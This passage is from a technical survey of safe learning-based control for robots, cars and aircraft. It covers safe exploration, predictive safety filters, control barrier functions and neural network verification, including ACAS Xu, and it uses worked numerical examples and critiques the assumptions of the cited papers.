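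They train a neural network beforehand on data from similar systems and adapt only its last layer during the run. This replaces the assumption of a known norm or Lipschitz constant, so the guarantee depends on how well those data represent the new system. They also assume bounded disturbances and the safe start described earlier. They tested the method in simulation and on a free-flyer, a laboratory robot that imitates a spacecraft moving in a plane. If uncertainty about the payload prevents the robot from reaching its goal safely, the robot first makes safe movements to reduce that uncertainty.

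Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, went further and proved that a machine can learn enough to perform nearly optimally, without ever being reset. They model the dynamics with Gaussian processes and keep a set of all models that fit the data. Each plan has to meet two conditions:

- Under every model in the set, the machine respects its limits and can end in a known safe set.
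- Under at least one model in the set, it reaches a state where the measurements would be informative.

If the machine reaches the informative state, it takes the measurement there. If it ends up somewhere else, the difference from the prediction still gives it information about the dynamics. It doesn't have to return to the safe set each time, as long as it is able to.

With probability 1 − δ, the machine stays safe throughout and learns the dynamics to a chosen accuracy in finite time, though noise limits that accuracy. The assumptions include a known norm limit for each component of the dynamics, bounded noise, Lipschitz dynamics and an initial safe set in which the controller can steer the machine. The test tasks were car racing and flying a drone through a cluttered space with aerodynamic effects. Vignola and colleagues also assumed a known norm limit in 2026, so the move from tuning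 settings to learning dynamics hasn't removed the assumption that Fiedler and colleagues criticised.

### Starting from a cautious controller

Engineers often already have a controller that is safe but slow, perhaps from a simulator or old recordings. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), uses such a controller as a fallback. Before the machine executes a command from the learner, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the command is executed and the fallback then takes over. The command goes through only if the total is below the budget d. With a budget of 1 and a cost so far of 0.6, a command with an estimated future cost of 0.3 goes through. If the estimate is 0.5, the fallback takes over immediately.

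The learner trains in a learned model of the machine, where an attempt ends as soon as the cautious controller would step in. The learner then receives the reward that the cautious controller is expected to earn from that point, which encourages behaviour that is safe and better than the cautious controller's.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, every episode respects the budget. They assume Gaussian noise, known Lipschitz constants, a known bound on the norm of the dynamics, and a cautious controller that meets the budget under every model considered possible at the start. But the budget limits an expected cost in which later costs count less. Suppose a crash costs 1, the budget is 0.03 and costs are discounted by 1 per cent per step. A controller that always crashes at step 350 then has a cost of 0.99³⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0297, which is within the budget.

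The proof also requires a heavy penalty on model uncertainty. With the same discount, 12 state variables, and costs and kernel values of at most 1, the penalty is about 440 · β/σ per unit of uncertainty, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The model must therefore be very accurate before the learner can act under the theorem. The experiments used neural networks instead of Gaussian processes. SOOPER was safer and performed better than the methods it was compared with on two collections of simulated tasks, RWRL and Safety Gym. The researchers also ran it on real hardware.

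### Where exploration has to stop

On the dial, LoSBO can certify the next setting only if the measured margin is at least 0.3 m, made up of 0.1 m for the measurement error and 0.2 m for the step. Below that, exploration stops even if the next setting is safe. LoSBO also cannot reach safe settings that lie beyond unsafe ones. For the same reason, Prajapat and colleagues limit their guarantee to behaviour that the machine can reach through a continuous series of safe changes.

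Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, analyse this limit for machines without randomness. For each state and command, their model gives a set of possible next states that must always contain the true one. The feasible zone contains the state-command pairs from which the machine can stay safe whichever of the possible next states occurs. Data from inside the zone shrink these sets, which enlarges the zone and lets the machine collect new data. The process ends at an equilibrium, where the zone can't grow under the current model and no data from the zone can improve the model further.

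Yang and colleagues prove that the zone can't grow unless data from inside it carry information about states outside. This requires some form of continuity, such as a known Lipschitz constant. Without it, the learner can't infer whether states outside the zone are safe, just as the delivery robot can't infer whether the untested floor panel is safe.

Their guarantee is worst-case and has no δ, but it requires a correct initial model and the ability to start each run from any chosen state. On classic control tasks, their algorithm had no violations and reached the equilibrium within a few iterations. Finding the best possible model exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it quickly in general, so the algorithm removes only outcomes that a simpler test rules out. This approximation is safe because the controller still guards against some outcomes that the data could already have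 excluded.

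## Filters that correct a learned controller's commands

The reachability quadrotor needed a safe set computed in advance, and its safety controller always applied the strongest correction. A gentler safety filter checks each of the learned controller's commands and replaces any that it can't certify as safe with the closest command that it can certify.

Two common designs are the predictive safety filter, which looks for a backup plan at every step, and the filter based on a control barrier function, which tests each command against a single inequality. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, used a predictive filter on a 1:28 scale remote-controlled racing car. To their knowledge, this was the first experiment with such a filter on a machine that complex and fast-moving.

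### A backup plan for every command

Suppose the learned controller proposes the command u_d. The filter looks for a plan of N commands, u₀ to u_N₋₁, that solves this problem:

minimise ‖u_d − u₀‖²

subject to

- x₀ = the current state
- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ)
- xᵢ in X and uᵢ in U, for i = 0, …, N − 1
- x_N in S_f

X contains the permitted states, here those with the car on the track, and U contains the permitted commands. S_f is the terminal set, a region of X in which a known, simple controller can keep the machine forever. The machine executes only u₀, and the filter then solves the problem again from the new state. If some plan starts with u_d itself, the minimum is zero and the learner's command goes through unchanged. (The racing filter also has a small penalty on abrupt changes of command.)

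In the example of the car in front of the wall, suppose the brakes can slow the car at 8 m/s², the learner proposes a new command every 0.1 s, and the terminal set is standstill. The car is 28 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and the learner wants to hold its speed. After one step the car would be 26 m away and could still stop in 25 m, so the filter passes the command. At the next step the learner proposes the same command, but no plan can start with it because it would leave only 24 m to stop. The filter instead brakes at about 4 m/s², the closest command that still leaves a plan, and from the next step on the car has to brake fully.

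### Why a plan today means a plan tomorrow

The filter plans only N steps ahead, but its guarantee covers unlimited time. Suppose the plan it finds at the current step passes through the states x₁, x₂, …, x_N.

1. The machine executes u₀. If the model is exact, it is now in x₁.
2. The remaining commands u₁, …, u_N₋₁ lead from x₁ through the same permitted states as before and end in x_N. They form a plan that is one command too short.
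3. Because x_N is in the terminal set, the simple controller has a permitted command for it, and this command leads to another state in the terminal set.
4. Adding that command to the end gives a complete plan that meets every condition.

So a plan will exist tomorrow, and by the same argument on every later day. Control engineers call this recursive feasibility. The proof assumes nothing about the learner, so the learner can propose anything, but the filter needs a first plan, an exact model and a forward invariant terminal set.

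The proof also provides a fallback if the search fails, because the previous plan, shifted forward by one step, is still valid. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) uses this fallback in a filter that draws plans at random, stores a safe one and returns to it if none of the next draws is safe. An unlucky draw can therefore cause an unnecessary intervention but not a crash, and the probability in the title applies only to unnecessary interventions. Safety follows from the induction, provided the dynamics are known and free of disturbances.

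Park and colleagues point out that if the terminal set is standstill, the plan has to last longer than the machine takes to stop. The car at 20 m/s needs 2.5 s. Tearle and colleagues planned only 0.75 s ahead (60 steps at 80 steps a second), but their terminal set contained states in which the racing car drives forwards near the centre line at a steady speed, so the plan didn't have to end with the car stopped.

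### The racing car

The car's model has six state variables (two for position, one for heading and three for motion), two commands and a nonlinear formula for the tyre forces. Tearle and colleagues computed the terminal set for 21 curvatures, with bends as tight as 40 cm in radius. They then searched from 1,000 random starting points for states from which the car would leave the set, and found none. Such a search can miss a bad state, so the result is good evidence but not a proof.

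In the first experiment, a person drove the car with a joystick on a track 80 cm wide. The filter hardly changed the commands until the driver deliberately failed to steer around corners and swerved towards the wall. The filter then corrected the steering and throttle, and the car stayed on the track.

In the second, a neural network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons drove the car. Its inputs were five numbers for the car's motion relative to the track and 30 for the curvature of the next 1.5 m. It was trained with DAgger. In this method the learner drives, an expert controller labels every state the learner reaches with the command the expert would have chosen, and the network retrains on all the labels. In the first episode the network kept steering to cut corners, and the filter had to intervene repeatedly. By the fifth (the fourth, according to a caption) there were almost no major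 interventions, and the path was closer to the expert's. Overrides had slowed the quadrotor's learning because they hid the effects of its own commands. That matters less with DAgger, since the expert's label for a state doesn't depend on which command the car executed.

The car stayed on the track during training too. But the published results are plots of a few laps without any count of failures, so they don't support an estimate of how often the filter would fail. Nor does the proof fully cover the car:

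- The researchers turned the track limits and the terminal condition into soft constraints, which the plan may violate at a high price. The computer then always has a command to send, but the existence of a plan no longer implies that the car stays on the track.
- The terminal set is invariant only while the curvature is constant. At the joints between straights and bends, they relied on the observation that the controller coped in practice.
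- The induction needs an exact model, and a formula for tyre forces is an approximation.

The guarantee for the physical car is therefore empirical. *Chronos and CRS* (2022) describes the same filter on another miniature car. Racing is still a test case for newer versions, and *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) applies a learned filter to a vehicle model with eight state variables on an oval course with bends of 12 m radius.

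### One inequality instead of a plan

A control barrier function replaces the plan with a number h(x), which is zero or more in the safe region and negative outside it. The filter permits a command only if

rate of change of h ≥ −γ · h

where γ is a positive constant. With γ = 0.5 per second, h may fall at 12 units per second when it is 24, but only at 1 when it is 2. At zero it may not fall at all. A quantity that obeys this rule is never less than h(0)·e^(−γt), so it can't become negative.

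For a machine with dynamics ẋ = f(x) + g(x)·u, the condition is linear in the command. The filter then solves a small optimisation, known as a quadratic program:

minimise ‖u − u_d‖² subject to ∇h(x) · ( f(x) + g(x)·u ) ≥ −γ · h(x)

With a single inequality, the answer has a direct formula, so the filter is very fast. But the filter doesn't look ahead, so the function h must already account for any later danger.

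For the car, the obvious choice is the gap to the wall, h = z. This fails for the same reason as with the mass on the rail, because the command has no immediate effect on the position. The function has to include the speed. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates*, use one from cruise control,

h = z − 1.8v

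which is positive as long as the gap is longer than the distance the car covers in 1.8 seconds. If the obstacle ahead is stationary and the car brakes at a, then h changes at the rate −v + 1.8a. The condition becomes

a ≥ (v − γh) / 1.8

With γ = 0.5 and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter requires the following.

| Gap | h | Braking required |
|---|---|---|
| 76 m | 40 | none |
| 60 m | 24 | 4.4 m/s² |
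| 50 m | 14 | 7.2 m/s² |
| 40 m | 4 | 10.0 m/s² |
| 36 m | 0 | 11.1 m/s² |

If the learner proposes braking at 2 m/s² with a gap of 60 m, the filter increases the braking to 4.4 m/s². If the learner proposes 6 m/s², the filter leaves the command unchanged.

### When the brakes have limits

In the last two rows, the required braking exceeds the car's maximum of 8 m/s². At a gap of 40 m the filter permits no command, even though full braking would stop the car safely in 25 m. On the boundary, where h = 0, the required braking is v/1.8, so the car can't meet the condition above 14.4 m/s.

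At higher speeds the error becomes dangerous. At 30 m/s with a gap of 54 m, h is exactly zero, so the state counts as safe. But the car needs 56.25 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 6 m/s even if it brakes fully from the start. At every speed above 28.8 m/s, the set h ≥ 0 includes states from which the car cannot stop in time.

A function is a control barrier function only if some permitted command satisfies the inequality at every state in question. With limited brakes, z − 1.8v doesn't qualify over the full range of speeds. The spare distance does:

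h = z − v²/16

The condition is then a ≥ 8(1 − γh/v), which never requires more than 8 m/s² inside the safe set. At 20 m/s and a gap of 40 m, it requires 5 m/s². But the 16 in the formula is twice the braking limit, so the designer has to know that limit before writing down h. A valid function is much harder to find for machines with many state variables.

### Making room for model error

Both designs rely on the model f. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even small differences between the model and the machine can make a predictive filter fail. The standard remedy is constraint tightening, which means planning with stricter limits than the real ones so that a bounded error can't push the machine past the real limits.

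As an invented example, suppose the model mispredicts the racing car's sideways position by up to 1 mm per step, and these errors add up. The filter then requires the plan to stay 1 mm inside the track limits at the first step, 2 mm at the second and 60 mm at the sixtieth. This preserves the induction, because a state planned i + 1 steps ahead has a margin of i + 1 mm. One step later, that state is i steps ahead and the car may be 1 mm off, which leaves the i mm that the filter requires. The terminal controller must also pull the car inwards far enough to absorb the error at the end of the plan.

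The margin leaves the car only 34 cm on either side of the centre line at the end of the plan, instead of 40 cm. With an error of 7 mm per step, the required margin grows to 42 cm. This is more than the 40 cm available, so the filter cannot find a plan even when the car is standing on the centre line.

A corrective controller inside the plan greatly limits how far errors accumulate. If it removes a tenth of the accumulated deviation at every step, an error of 7 mm per step never adds up to more than 7 cm. In fast manoeuvres, however, real errors can also grow from one step to the next, which widens the margins further.

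The original paper on nonlinear predictive filters, *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), proves that a tightening exists if the model error is small enough, and that the machine then stays safe with a stated probability provided the filter finds a first plan. It also notes that a given error bound can make the problem unsolvable from the start, in which case the designer has to change the tightening or improve the model.

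Barrier functions need the same kind of margin. If the brakes may deliver 1 m/s² less than the model predicts, the filter must command 1 m/s² more. On the edge of the old safe set, it would have to command 9 m/s², which exceeds the 8 m/s² limit. The set therefore has to shrink until 7 m/s² of braking is enough, which increases the required gap at 20 m/s from 25 m to 28.6 m.

Wabersich and Zeilinger designed a recovery mechanism for a filter that can no longer find a plan. The mechanism solves a second problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution. They prove that the resulting commands bring the machine back towards states where the original filter works, and they demonstrate the mechanism on numerical examples. The machine may cross a limit on the way back, so recovery is useful after a near miss but can't undo a collision.

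### Learning the dynamics before reaching the edge

Capone and colleagues handle the loss of permitted commands differently. They claim the first algorithm that guarantees safety through online learning without a prior model or a safe backup controller. Their learner knows a barrier function h but not f or g, which it models with Gaussian processes. A command passes the cautious test if

estimated rate of h ≥ −α(h) + L · β · σ

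α(h) replaces γh, σ is the model's uncertainty about the command's effect, β scales σ into an error bound, and L limits how fast h changes with the state. At first σ is large and no command passes. The learner then tries the command with the highest optimistic value (the estimated rate plus L·β·σ), measures what happens and updates the model.

This can't go on forever. Capone and colleagues assume that in every state, some permitted command gives a true rate of at least −α(h) + ε, with a fixed ε above zero. The optimistic value of the command chosen is therefore at least that high. If the command still fails the cautious test, its cautious value is below −α(h). The two values differ by 2·L·β·σ, so

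2 · L · β · σ > ε

So every failed test comes with a measurement at a point where the model was still very uncertain. If the dynamics are smooth enough, this can happen at most ΔN times.

The learner has to take these measurements before the machine reaches the edge of the safe set. Capone and colleagues assume a known limit M on how fast the state can change under any command, so h can't fall faster than L·M. The learner has at least h/(L·M) seconds and must sample at intervals of

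Δt = h / ( L · M · ΔN )

For the cruise-control function at 20 m/s and a gap of 60 m, h is 24 and L is about 2.06. If the state changes by at most 21.5 units per second, the learner has 0.54 s before h could reach zero. The paper's simulations use an interval of 10 microseconds, which allows about 54,000 measurements in that time. The time shrinks in proportion to h closer to the edge, so the required sampling rate grows without limit.

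(The published formula for ΔN appears to be too low. The proof replaces ΔN with a power of itself partway through and never reverses the step. With two state variables and one command, the power is 6. The number of measurements is still finite, but the necessary sampling rate could be far higher.)

### What the learner already knows

The claim doesn't contradict the example of the two buildings, in which a robot couldn't try an unknown floor panel without risking a fall. That argument applies only when prior knowledge leaves a fatal outcome possible, and here prior knowledge rules it out.

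A driver may know that a car can brake at 8 m/s² but not which pedal is the brake. With plenty of road ahead, the driver can touch each pedal briefly, feel the effect and brake in time. This works because no pedal can destroy the car instantly and one of them is certain to be the brake. For the robot, the limit M establishes the first condition and the barrier function the second. A robot so close to the edge of the safe region that it has no time left to learn is like a person stepping on a floor panel that gives way at once.

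"Without a prior model" therefore means that the learner starts with no estimate of the dynamics, though it is given limits on them. For the spare-distance function, knowing that h is valid requires knowing how hard the car can brake. The learner needs no backup controller because a safe command is known to exist in every state and the learner has time to find it.

The proof also assumes that the machine starts strictly inside the safe set and that the learner measures the rate of change of the state with normally distributed noise. The learner must know the noise level and an upper bound on the norm of the dynamics, the same bound that Fiedler and colleagues found hard to justify for Bayesian optimisation. Even then, safety holds only with probability 1 − δ. The proof allows no time for computation, so the computer would have to update the Gaussian process between one measurement and the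 next.

Capone and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, with a sampling interval they chose by hand because the one derived from theory can be very conservative. In the cruise-control test, the learner had no permitted command for much of the first six seconds, but h stayed above zero for all 100 seconds. In the quadrotor test, the learner had permitted commands again after two seconds. The quadrotor's thrust limit was 15,000, about 1,500 times gravity if the unit is m/s², so the test provides little evidence about machines with weak actuators. In a further test with 100 starting states per machine, both sometimes failed at low sampling rates, though less often than with random exploration.

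### Adaptive systems

Adaptive control is a more traditional way to learn during operation. It continuously adjusts a controller's parameters until the machine behaves like a chosen reference model. The theory guarantees that the machine eventually follows the reference, but it can hit an obstacle before then.

Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy (2026), in *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties*, place the filter in front of the reference model, whose dynamics are known exactly. The filter corrects the command sent to this model, and the adaptive controller makes the real machine follow it. The barrier condition includes an extra margin to cover the difference between the machine and the model. One part of the margin shrinks as the machine follows the model more closely. Another part depends on fixed bounds on the parameter errors,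 so it remains after the controller has adapted unless the designer tightens those bounds.

The guarantee is worst-case, with no allowed probability of failure δ. It covers linear machines with constant unknown parameters, known limits on the parameter errors and no outside disturbances. Even then, there can be states where no command satisfies the filter's condition. If the actuators' strength is very uncertain, a larger command may increase the possible error more than the intended effect. Autenrieb and colleagues therefore assume that a command of zero already satisfies the condition in all such states.

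In their simulation, a quadrotor had to fly around a sphere even though its model was wrong. It hit the sphere under two standard filters but not under the new one. Two earlier adaptive filters also prevented a collision, but with more oscillation. However, the barrier function h printed for this test depends only on position, while the commands are accelerations. As with the gap z, the command has no immediate effect on h, so the example as printed doesn't meet the theorem's assumption.

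### Neural-network models

Gaussian processes become slow with large amounts of data, so researchers in reinforcement learning usually model complex machines with an ensemble of neural networks. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, built a predictive filter called UPSi on such an ensemble. It surrounds the plan with a tube that should contain every possible outcome and requires the whole tube to stay within the limits. The plan must also stay where the networks agree. UPSi measures this with the ratio

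noise variance / ( noise variance + variance between the networks )

which is close to 1 where the networks agree and close to 0 where they don't. Without this requirement, the search for a plan tends to find places where a wrong prediction makes a dangerous command look safe.

According to the theorem, the tube contains all possible outcomes if the noise is bounded. This worst-case guarantee assumes that the networks have almost no systematic error wherever they agree. But networks trained on the same data can all make the same error, just as all the simulators in SPiDR could be wrong about the same road. UPSi also needs a safe initial controller.

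Frauenknecht and colleagues checked the tube on a simulated cart with a pole, and all 100,000 runs stayed inside it. For the learning experiments they simplified the calculation of the tube, left out the corrective controller and made the constraints soft, and they state that these changes break the formal guarantees. In simulations of a pendulum, the cart and a drone with 12 state variables, UPSi caused substantially fewer violations than an earlier filter that used neural networks, with similar performance. The evidence for the simplified system is therefore empirical, and the optimisation is still too slow for real machines.

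### A budget for disturbances

Tightening against the largest possible disturbance assumes that it acts all the time, which is overly cautious if disturbances are strong but brief. *LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) instead assumes that the disturbances over a whole run add up to less than a limit D. For each state, it defines J as the smallest total disturbance that could cause a failure under a fixed fallback controller. If J is at least D, the fallback keeps the machine safe, so the learner can have control while J is above D.

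For the car, the fallback is full braking, and the size of a disturbance is the braking it removes multiplied by its duration. The most harmful disturbance is a single push at the start, so J = √(16z) − v. At 20 m/s and 40 m from the wall, J is 5.3 m/s. If a patch of ice reduces the braking by 5 m/s² for one second, the total is 5 m/s, which is less than J, and the car stops after 36.6 m. A filter designed for the same loss at all times would assume braking of only 3 m/s² and require a gap of 66.7 m.

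But a weak disturbance that never stops will eventually use up any budget. If a headwind becomes a steady tailwind and changes the car's acceleration by 0.1 m/s², the accumulated effect reaches 5 m/s after 50 seconds.

With the exact J, the guarantee holds for every disturbance within the budget. For complex machines, So and colleagues approximate J by using reinforcement learning to train an adversary to cause failures with as little effort as possible. They state that the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to the learned version. Their evidence for that version is empirical, like the result for the racing car. In one test, a real four-legged Unitree Go2 had to pass four waypoints while a small drone turned towards it at random. In training, the drone had always flown straight. Over 30-second runs, the new filter gave the Go2 the highest safety rate, ahead of a filter trained against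 a constant worst-case disturbance.

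## Proving a trained neural network controller safe before use

If a controller stops learning before it enters service, engineers can try to prove in advance that its commands never lead to a failure, rather than rely on a safety filter to check every command while the machine is running. The trained network is then a fixed formula, so a computer can reason about whole ranges of inputs instead of testing them one by one.

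Researchers developed many of these methods on the neural networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second, the system advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right (1.5 or 3 degrees per second) or reports "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary. An early design looked up the advice in a table of more than 2 GB. Its developers worried that certified aircraft computers lacked the memory for it, so they trained 45 small neural networks, which together take up less than 3 MB, to imitate the table. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height. The network calculates a score for each of the five options from the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and the system chooses the option with the lowest score.

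### The first proofs

The developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network also produces outputs for all the inputs between the tested ones. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a method that covers every input in a given range, and used it to check ten properties of these networks.

Katz and colleagues proved that none of the 42 networks they tested reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The proof took just under eight hours. They also tried to prove that the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They succeeded for 41 networks in about 110 hours, but the program ran out of time on the other four. The method can also find mistakes. One network was supposed to either continue a weak left turn or report "clear of conflict" when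 the vertical separation was large, but the program found an input for which it did neither.

### Bounds and cases

The neurons in these networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each one adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with one input x, two ReLUs and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

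(They state that the output always equals the input, but these equations give y = |x|, so this is true only if x isn't negative.)

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The simplest method calculates the range of each layer's outputs from the range of its inputs. Both h₁ and h₂ are between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the claim, because it allows h₁ and h₂ to be 1 at the same time, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

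The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If x is between 0 and 1, h₂ is zero and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, h₁ is zero and y is again at most 1. Together the cases cover every input, so the claim is true.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. Over this range, each ReLU lies below a straight line:

h₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2

Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN passes straight-line bounds like these through a network and, where they are still too loose, splits the problem into cases. It won the annual competition for neural network verifiers in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and again in 2026.

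Each split doubles the number of cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. In practice, they often had to split only about a tenth of the ReLUs before the bounds settled the rest. The property about distant aircraft still took 1.5 million splits.

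### Good advice that ends in a collision

None of the ten properties guarantees that the aircraft stay apart. Whether they do depends on how they move after each piece of advice and on what the networks advise next. Bak and Tran (2022) therefore analysed the networks and both aircraft together in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

The assumptions favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed all advice exactly and immediately, and the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. Every encounter started with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart. A failure meant a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally at the same height.

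Bak and Tran rounded the state before passing it to a network, so the network had only a finite number of possible inputs. They divided all the failure states into about 1.27 million small regions. For each region, their program calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, then ran the networks to check which of those positions would have produced the advice needed to lead the aircraft into that region. It repeated this until no earlier positions were left or it reached a permitted starting position.

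The program found failures within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed these encounters with the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still came too close. In one encounter, a faster aircraft approached from behind. The slower aircraft was already moving out of the faster one's path, but the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the failure, just as the measured angle to the other aircraft jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

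Random simulation rarely found such cases. In 1.5 million encounters at constant relative height, it found about 17 failures on average. When the relative height changed, it found roughly one failure per 14 batches of that size. In 150 million simulations at constant relative height, the protected aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second in any failure, but the backward analysis found a failure at 882 feet per second.

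Bak and Tran then limited the protected aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and proved safety for this range in 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The proof covers the networks with rounded inputs, so an aircraft would have to round its inputs the same way. It also checks the distance between the aircraft only once per second. Two aircraft approaching at a combined 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, between two checks. Bak and Tran suggest enlarging the sets of states to close this gap.

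A network can therefore meet its own specification while the machine it controls fails. For the car in front of the wall, suppose a proof shows that the network brakes fully whenever the gap is below 20 m. At 20 m/s the car needs 25 m to stop, so it would still hit the wall.

Whether a system is safe can also depend on how the pilot responds. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on VerticalCAS, a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. At one initial descent rate, three verifiers proved that the aircraft stay apart for ten seconds if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but the same networks lead to a near mid-air collision if the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

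### How far ahead the proofs reach

Sasaki and colleagues report on a yearly comparison of programs that verify a network and a machine together. These programs start with a set of states and calculate a slightly larger set that contains every possible next state. They repeat this step by step, and the machine is safe for the period covered if none of these sets touches a failure state. In 2026, four programs attempted 12 problems, including these:

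| Machine | State variables | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor reaching and holding a height | 12 | 5 s | Two programs proved it, in 33 s and 58 min |
| Simple aeroplane | 12 | 2 s | Three programs found a violation |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | Two programs proved it, in 135 s and 412 s |
| The same robot, training for robustness | 4 | 6 s | Four programs proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
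| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 10 s | One program proved it for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No program proved it for the full starting set |

None of the controllers had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The programs solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, although one had become much faster.

The two hardest problems have only four state variables, so the number of variables isn't the only difficulty. Each step adds a little imprecision, which enlarges the input range for the next step. The cart's controller makes 50 decisions per second, so the imprecision can accumulate over 500 steps. The successful proof covered only 40 per cent of each variable's starting range, or about 2.6 per cent of the original volume. In simulations, the spacecraft's flights looked stable, but the calculated sets grew until they were useless. The spacecraft's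 speed limit also depends on its distance from the target, and this nonlinear condition is difficult for the programs to handle.

How the designer trains the controller can matter more than the choice of verifier. One verifier took 412 seconds to verify the robot's ordinary controller but only 2.3 seconds for the robust one. The robust controller had learned from sets of nearby states instead of single states, which made its behaviour easier to bound.

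These proofs cover only a fixed period. The proof for the quadrotor shows that its controller is safe for five seconds from the given starting states, but doesn't cover any time after that.

### Training a certificate with the controller

To cover unlimited time, a designer can train a second network that makes it enough to check a single step. This second network calculates a number V(x) for each state. Write x⁺ for the state that follows x under the trained controller π:

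x⁺ = f(x, π(x))

V is a Lyapunov function if it is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and if

V(x⁺) < V(x)

for every other state in the region. V then decreases at every step, so a machine that starts with V ≤ c never exceeds c. If the set of states with V ≤ c lies inside the checked region and contains no failure states, it is forward invariant and the machine never fails.

A barrier certificate uses a function h that is negative in the failure set and at least zero at the start. The proof shows that no step takes h from zero or more to a negative value. The machine doesn't have to approach a target. The filters described earlier use such a function to correct commands during operation, whereas here the proof shows that the trained controller needs no correction.

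As an invented example, take a balancing machine that falls if it leans more than 10 degrees. Without a command, its lean x grows by 20 per cent per step, so x⁺ = 1.2x + u. The trained controller is

u = −0.7 · max(0, x) + 0.7 · max(0, −x)

which is a small ReLU network equal to −0.7x. For V, we can reuse the network from the earlier example, V(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|. The verifier again considers two cases. If x is positive, the next lean is 0.5x, so V halves. If x is negative, V halves too. A machine that starts within 10 degrees therefore stays within 10 degrees forever.

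For a real machine, nobody knows a suitable V beforehand. The usual method trains both networks to reduce a penalty such as

average of max(0, V(x⁺) − V(x) + ε)

over sampled states, where ε is a small required decrease. A verifier then searches the whole region for a state that violates the condition. If it finds one, that state joins the training data and training continues. If it proves that there is none, the certificate is valid. Chang, Roohi and Gao published a loop of this kind in 2019, in *Neural Lyapunov Control*.

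The final check matters because, as with DeepReach, training makes the penalty small only at the sampled states. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) lists the validity of learned certificates as an open problem. It describes the main obstacle to wider use as machines with many state variables, or with states that the controller can't fully observe. A failed search for V doesn't show that the machine is unsafe, because a different V might have worked.

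The certificates that verifiers can check are still small. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with networks of up to 138 million parameters, but the largest network classifies images. Image problems usually involve small changes to one picture, whereas a certificate has to hold over a whole region of states. One set of certificate problems used networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, and another used a network with 275 parameters and six inputs. The ACAS Xu networks, with 13,000 parameters each, were still among the test problems nine years after the first proofs. However, in 2025 the α,β-CROWN team reported that a new technique had cut the time for verifying neural Lyapunov functions by more than half.

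A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. The verifier competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, was written largely by an AI coding assistant over two months. Rounding can also undermine a proof. Many verifiers' proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the controller's computer rounds, and Ladner and colleagues note that a result very close to a limit can change with the details of the calculation. Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged that their program, which also rounds, didn't strictly guarantee its results.

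### What no program can decide

Faster computers won't produce a verifier that settles every case. An aircraft that follows ACAS Xu is a hybrid system, which means that it moves continuously but switches between rules, in this case when it changes from one turn to another. *What's Decidable About Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya, 1995) shows that a program can always determine whether a hybrid system can reach a bad state if, for example, every variable changes at a rate within fixed limits and is reset whenever those limits change. But the paper also proves that the question is undecidable for even slightly more general systems, which means that no program can answer it correctly for all of them.

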